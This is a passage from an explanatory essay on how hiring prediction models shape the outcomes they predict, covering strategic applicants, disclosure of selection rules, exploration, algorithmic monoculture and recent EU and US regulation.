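| Half of the recruits, by lottery | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The better half at chess | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| The newcomers | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Choosing by chess gives half of the places to people who learn nothing from the course, as a lottery does. Chess still looks more informative afterwards, because all the newcomers who improve are good players. Choosing the newcomers doubles the gain. It also removes the difference in performance between newcomers and experienced recruits, so a model that used experience to predict performance would look worse even though the company was making the best use of its training.

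To find out who benefits most, the employer has to compare similar people with and without the course. It could do this by assigning places by lottery for a year. With 1,000 recruits, about 250 newcomers would take the course and 250 would not, and the difference of 0.4 between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.09.

Employers usually want to hire the people who will perform best, and selecting on chess helps find them even in world 1, where chess contributes nothing to the work. Society may gain much less, because the rejected applicants work somewhere else. If ability is equally useful in every job, the employer gains only what another company loses.

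### Which features to keep

An employer could use every feature that predicts performance, or only those that cause it. The first policy is more accurate, though sometimes only slightly. Suppose the employer in world 1 has an ability test that correlates 0.8 with true ability. If the employer hires the top tenth of applicants by the test alone, those hired perform 0.84 above average. Adding chess to the model raises this to 0.87.

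Applicants may then start to practise chess. If their practice is unrelated to ability and has a variance of 1, as in the earlier example, an employer that keeps its old weights returns to 0.84, while one that refits its model gets 0.85. The applicants have given up free time to practise, and the employer would struggle to detect the difference.

If the employer selects only on causes of performance, applicants who work on those features usually become better at the job. But the employer has to know what those causes are, and it can't learn that from its records alone. Taken literally, the policy would also rule out exams and ability tests, because their results don't cause good work, even though they can be good grounds for selection.

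Causal features also don't prevent feedback from the employer's own decisions. In world 2, where chess does improve people's work, giving chess players better training still raises the slope from 0.30 to 0.60. Features that people can't change, such as a young hockey player's birthday, don't prevent this feedback either.

A third option, mentioned under retraining, is to give chess less weight than the best fit to the data would. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* cites two economic analyses in which a decision-maker gains by committing to such a rule. Keeping that commitment is difficult because, once applicants practise less, every new analysis of the records will give the company a reason to increase the weight on chess.

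### Whether to disclose the criterion

Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, keeps its exact formula secret to make it harder for borrowers to game. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* examines when an employer is better off publishing its selection rule.

In the paper's model, some applicants are talented and others are not, and the employer can see two features of each applicant. One is a qualification that improves anybody's work and is easier for talented people to get. The other, such as wearing glasses in the paper's example, doesn't improve the work but is more common among the talented, and anybody who knows it matters can easily acquire it. If the employer keeps the selection rule secret, applicants can't guess that glasses matter, so they only decide whether to get the qualification. If the employer publishes the rule, everybody wears glasses, and glasses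 no longer predict talent.

Suppose 200 people, half of them talented, apply for jobs with a salary of 1. A talented recruit produces work worth 1.6, and any other recruit produces nothing. The qualification adds 0.4 to the value of either recruit's work. Getting it costs talented people 0.5 and the others 1.2. Of the applicants, 75 of the talented and 25 of the others wear glasses.

With a secret rule, the employer hires everybody who wears glasses. A talented applicant already has a 75% chance of a job, so it isn't worth paying 0.5 for a qualification that would make the job certain, and nobody does. The 100 recruits produce work worth 120 and are paid 100 in salaries, leaving a profit of 20.

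With a published rule, talented applicants can stand out only by getting the qualification, and all of them do. The others don't, because it would cost them more than the salary. The employer hires the 100 talented applicants, who produce work worth 200, and its profit rises to 100. The applicants do worse as a group. The same number earn a salary as before, but those hired now spend 50 between them on qualifications instead of nothing, and the untalented have no chance of a job.

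Publishing the rule can also backfire. If the qualification cost even talented people more than the salary, nobody would get it. The employer then couldn't tell applicants apart, and since an average applicant produces only 0.8, it would hire nobody and lose its profit of 20.

Publishing never helps the employer in this model if applicants make the same choice about the qualification either way. It can help if it leads more of them to get the qualification and the gain outweighs the lost information. This can make publishing more attractive when the hidden feature predicts well. If glasses gave talented applicants a 90% chance of a job, they would skip any qualification that cost more than a tenth of the salary, instead of a quarter. When the employer prefers to publish, applicants would usually prefer secrecy, but sometimes both sides gain from publishing.

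The result depends on the employer having a better criterion than glasses to use instead. An employer in world 1 that looks only at chess would gain nothing by announcing that it does, because applicants would respond by practising chess. An employer that also considers a relevant qualification might gain, if its preference for chess players has been letting good applicants be selected without that qualification.

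### Anticipating the response

An employer can refit its selection rule to each year's data, or it can try to predict how people will respond to a rule before choosing one. Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, compared these approaches in a labour-market model that Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published in 1993. In this model, workers decide whether to acquire a skill, and the employer sees only the result of an imperfect test. Workers can't fake the result, so they can improve their chances only by acquiring the skill.

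Suppose that skilled workers pass the test 90% of the time and unskilled workers 30%. A job is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the employer requires the test, having the skill raises a worker's chance of a job by 0.6, so the 60% of workers whose cost is below 0.6 acquire it. A skilled recruit earns the employer 1, and an unskilled one costs it 0.1. The employer makes an average of 0.53 per applicant.

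Judging by its records, the employer could have made 0.56 by hiring everybody, because the test turned away some skilled workers and unskilled recruits do little harm. An employer that reacts to its records will therefore drop the test. But the next applicants then have no reason to acquire the skill, and the employer loses 0.1 on each of them. It stops hiring, so workers still have no reason to acquire the skill, and the records never show a reason to start again. An employer that foresaw this would keep the test.

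Somerstep and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about wages and the accuracy of the test, employers that anticipate how workers will respond end up with a more skilled workforce than those that settle on a stable rule. They also make at least as much money.

Anticipation can reduce discrimination in this model too. Suppose an unskilled recruit costs the employer 0.5 instead of 0.1. Requiring the test is now stable, since hiring everybody would bring in less. But hiring nobody from a group is also stable if nobody in it has acquired the skill. An employer could therefore test one group and shut out another that is just as capable, and both policies would be consistent with its records. An employer that anticipated the response would offer the test to both groups. Somerstep and colleagues proved a result of this kind for employers whose tests separate skilled from unskilled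 workers almost perfectly.

They then simulated a more complicated market in which workers can have any level of skill and, in some versions, employers compete over wages. Employers still gained from anticipating the response, and workers usually became more skilled. But workers were worse off on average, probably because they bore the burden of gaining the extra skill while the employer kept much of what it produced. Differences between groups no longer shrank much. The simulations don't use data from a real labour market, so they don't show which result is more common.

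Foresight helps the chess employer only if the employer correctly predicts what applicants will do. If the employer is in world 1 but demands better chess because it believes it is in world 2, where chess helps, it will get better chess players but the same work.

### Selecting some uncertain candidates

Under most selection rules, an employer hires the people predicted to do best, so it never learns how the others would have done. A company that has hired only chess players can't find out whether people who play the violin would be just as good. *Exploration* means selecting some people partly to learn about them.

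*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested this idea on past applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The researchers built two models to decide whom to interview. Both estimated how likely an applicant was to be hired after an interview and kept learning from the results. The first, an ordinary supervised learning model, selected the applicants with the highest estimates. The second added a bonus for uncertainty and selected those with the highest *plausible* chance. If two applicants each have an estimated chance of 20%, but the estimate could be off by 5 points for the first and 15 for the second, this model ranks the second applicant higher.

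| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees who are hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the ordinary model, but both did far better than the recruiters. Although the exploring model wasn't instructed to increase diversity, it chose more Black and Hispanic applicants because the company had fewer records of people like them, so its estimates for them were less certain. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the data didn't eliminate this increase.

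The company had no results for applicants it never interviewed, so Li and colleagues estimated them from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. This works if the recruiters had no other useful information, which is plausible because they chose using largely the same CVs and didn't meet anybody. Applicants were also randomly assigned to strict or lenient recruiters, and those who got past a strict one did no better afterwards than those who got past a lenient one. This suggests that the recruiters weren't detecting ability that the CVs didn't show.

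A live trial could still turn out differently. The models could learn only from applicants the company had interviewed, and applicants might change their CVs once they knew about the rule. The outcome the models predicted was getting hired, which depends on the company's own interviewers. If the interviewers prefer a certain type of person, a model that predicts their decisions will learn that preference. Li and colleagues could check performance ratings and promotions for a small group of recruits, and these seemed to agree with the models better than with the recruiters' choices.

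Exploration also doesn't reveal what would happen if the company treated people differently. If managers give the violinists they hire less training, the records will show that violinists do worse. Employers may also explore too little because their rivals benefit for free, which is the same reason Pallais gives for why employers hire too few beginners.

### How far one rule should reach

The harm from a bad rule depends on how many other chances people have. If one employer in twenty gives better training to chess players, people who don't play can still get trained elsewhere, but not if all twenty use the same rule.

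Suppose a vendor fits one model to the records of every employer in a market, but only a share s of them use its scores to allocate training. The market-wide feedback strength is then s × 0.5, and the slope settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.5s). The slope is 0.31 if one employer in twenty uses the scores, 0.40 if half do, and 0.60 if all do, so the model appears to work better as more employers use it.

*Performative Power*, the 2022 paper on this subject, proposes a measure of such influence. Take everything the company could do, such as each weight it could put on chess. For each option, calculate how far it would move each person from where they are now, and average this over the population. The company's *performative power* is the largest of these averages:

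P = max over f of the average over people u of distance(z(u), z_f(u)),

where z(u) is person u's current data and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company took action f. Suppose the chess employer uses a weight of 0.60 and could choose any weight from 0 to 0.60. Its largest effect comes from dropping the rule, which would change a recruit's performance by 0.30 times the size of their C. Since C is on average 0.80 away from zero, the employer's power over its own recruits is 0.24. If they make up 5% of the workers in the market, its power over the whole market is only 0.012.

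The measure shows how much change a company could cause, not whether that change is good or bad. A company with little power also has little to gain from steering the people it predicts, because it can hardly change them. The measure depends on the population and the options considered, so a vendor may have little power across the whole economy and still dominate one occupation.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied Pymetrics, a vendor with customers across many industries. Pymetrics asked applicants to play short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, planning and trust. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database, and it recommended applicants who played like the staff. It reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. The data cover 4.2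 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications. If each application independently had this chance of rejection, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected for all of them, as would about 0.02% of those who applied for ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

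The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But few people can apply for every job. When the researchers limited applicants to jobs that attracted similar people, applicants had to try 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

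These results show that rejections overlap, but not that the overlap is a mistake. Some people may suit fewer jobs than others, and accurate tests would then reject the same people repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, where rejections looked independent. But the designers of that experiment had made the CVs equally appealing, so we would expect less overlap there even if the companies all judged applicants the same way.

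*Algorithmic monoculture* usually means many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) tests the objection that it shuts some people out of work entirely. If companies share a ranking and each hires the highest-ranked person still available, someone rejected by one company can still be hired by another once the people ranked above them have taken jobs. With separate algorithms, someone ranked second by every company could end up without a job if each company hires one person and has a different first choice. The objection is more serious when a shared model rejects everybody below a fixed score, however many jobs are open. Pymetrics' standard recommendations worked like this, although some clients divided the scores into finer grades.

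The study doesn't measure how selection affected outcomes. Its data include the vendor's recommendations, but not who was hired, how well they worked, or whether rejected applicants later lost skills or stopped looking for work. To measure those effects, researchers would have to compare the careers of applicants who narrowly passed and those who narrowly failed.

### Whether to use predictions at all

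The chess correlation of 0.30 is a weak basis for a decision about one person. If you pick two applicants at random, the better chess player will do better work about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even after the training rule raises the correlation to 0.53, the better player will do better work only 68% of the time.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues oppose most uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future. Developers present such systems as accurate, fair and cheap, but the paper argues that they usually fall short of these claims. Besides the problems described earlier, the outcome in the data often isn't what the employer cares about, as when managers' ratings stand in for good work. Many life outcomes are also hard to predict for individuals, however much data the developer has. Adjusting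 a model can't fully repair errors that fall more heavily on some groups. People should also be able to contest a decision, but hearing their objections takes up the staff time that the system was supposed to save. The paper therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system.

The main reply is that employers have to choose somehow, and people also predict badly. In the hiring data that Li and colleagues studied, how likely recruiters were to select an applicant had almost no relationship to whether that applicant was hired after an interview. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on long experience with models in government to argue, in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, that a model only has to be better than what the organization does now, whether that is a manual rule, an informal bias or nothing. They cite a system for reducing pretrial detention,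 which its evaluators compared with the courts' existing way of setting priorities rather than with an ideal.

This is a good reason not to reject a model merely because it makes mistakes. But besides keeping its current practice, the employer could hold a lottery, train everybody a little, or ask applicants to do a sample of the work. A model that beats a careless recruiter may still be worse than these. A shared model can also repeat one mistake at hundreds of companies, whereas careless recruiters at different companies make different mistakes.

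The chess employer has a case for using the score in hiring until it finds a better test, because it gets better recruits that way than by lottery as long as applicants don't practise. But it has no good reason to use chess for training, however accurate the model becomes.

De Unánue and Sobrino also object to the search for stable models. They think research on performative prediction treats people's responses as a technical problem to solve, whereas every model used in an organization changes that organization, and the best model changes with it. They want the organization to keep checking what the model does and adjusting it, and the people affected to decide what counts as a good result. Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to change behaviour. Police departments, for example, have used models to identify officers at risk of misconduct so that supervisors can step in early and prevent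 it.

Stability is a poor goal because a stable model can still lead to bad decisions, but the stable point is still useful as a forecast. The chess employer can work out before it starts how much of the final slope it will cause itself. If it only watches the results from year to year, it may think it is discovering how important chess is.

Regular checks also work only if they measure the right thing. De Unánue and Sobrino recommend always testing a model on data from a later period than its training data. This catches patterns that have gone out of date, but not ones that the employer itself sustains. They also insist on judging a model by its effects compared with current practice, which would catch both kinds but requires a lottery or another fair comparison.

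### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention feedback loops. It classifies most AI systems for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after deployment must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also mitigate any feedback loops that remain.

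This duty covers only part of the problem. A model that has stopped learning can still change outcomes, as the chess rule does in its first year. It's also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if an employer replaces it with a newly fitted version each year. And the clause concerns *biased* outputs, while the chess employer's scores match its recruits' later performance once the slope has stopped changing.

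The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

In the United States, the main guidance on selection tests has been the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. They concern tests with an *adverse impact*, meaning that one group passes much less often than another. As a rule of thumb, a group's pass rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. An employer can defend such a test by showing that it is related to the job. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, acceptable evidence includes data showing that the test is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of job performance".

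Chess would meet this standard in all four worlds. With a correlation of 0.30, records of about 50 employees would typically be enough for statistical significance. The employer wouldn't have to explain the correlation. An employer that had produced half of the correlation by training chess players would have stronger evidence than one that had not.

The choice of data also affects whether adverse impact shows up. With all of pymetrics' positions pooled, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which easily meets the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its guidance allows a vendor to pool data from several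 employers, which can hide such differences.

The federal government is moving away from the Uniform Guidelines. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. It objected to holding employers liable for unequal results without regard to their likely intent. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the opinion called the guidelines' technical process for validating tests "incomprehensible". The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

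SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines. In an earlier agenda, the commission had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the commission has said its action would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

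Title VII has not changed. After the June opinion, a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* pointed out that workers can still sue over tests with an adverse impact. But the Justice Department would make such tests easier to defend. According to CWC's summary of the opinion, *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an employer would only have to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. Neither the old standard nor the proposed one requires an employer to check whether its own decisions produced the correlation it relies on.
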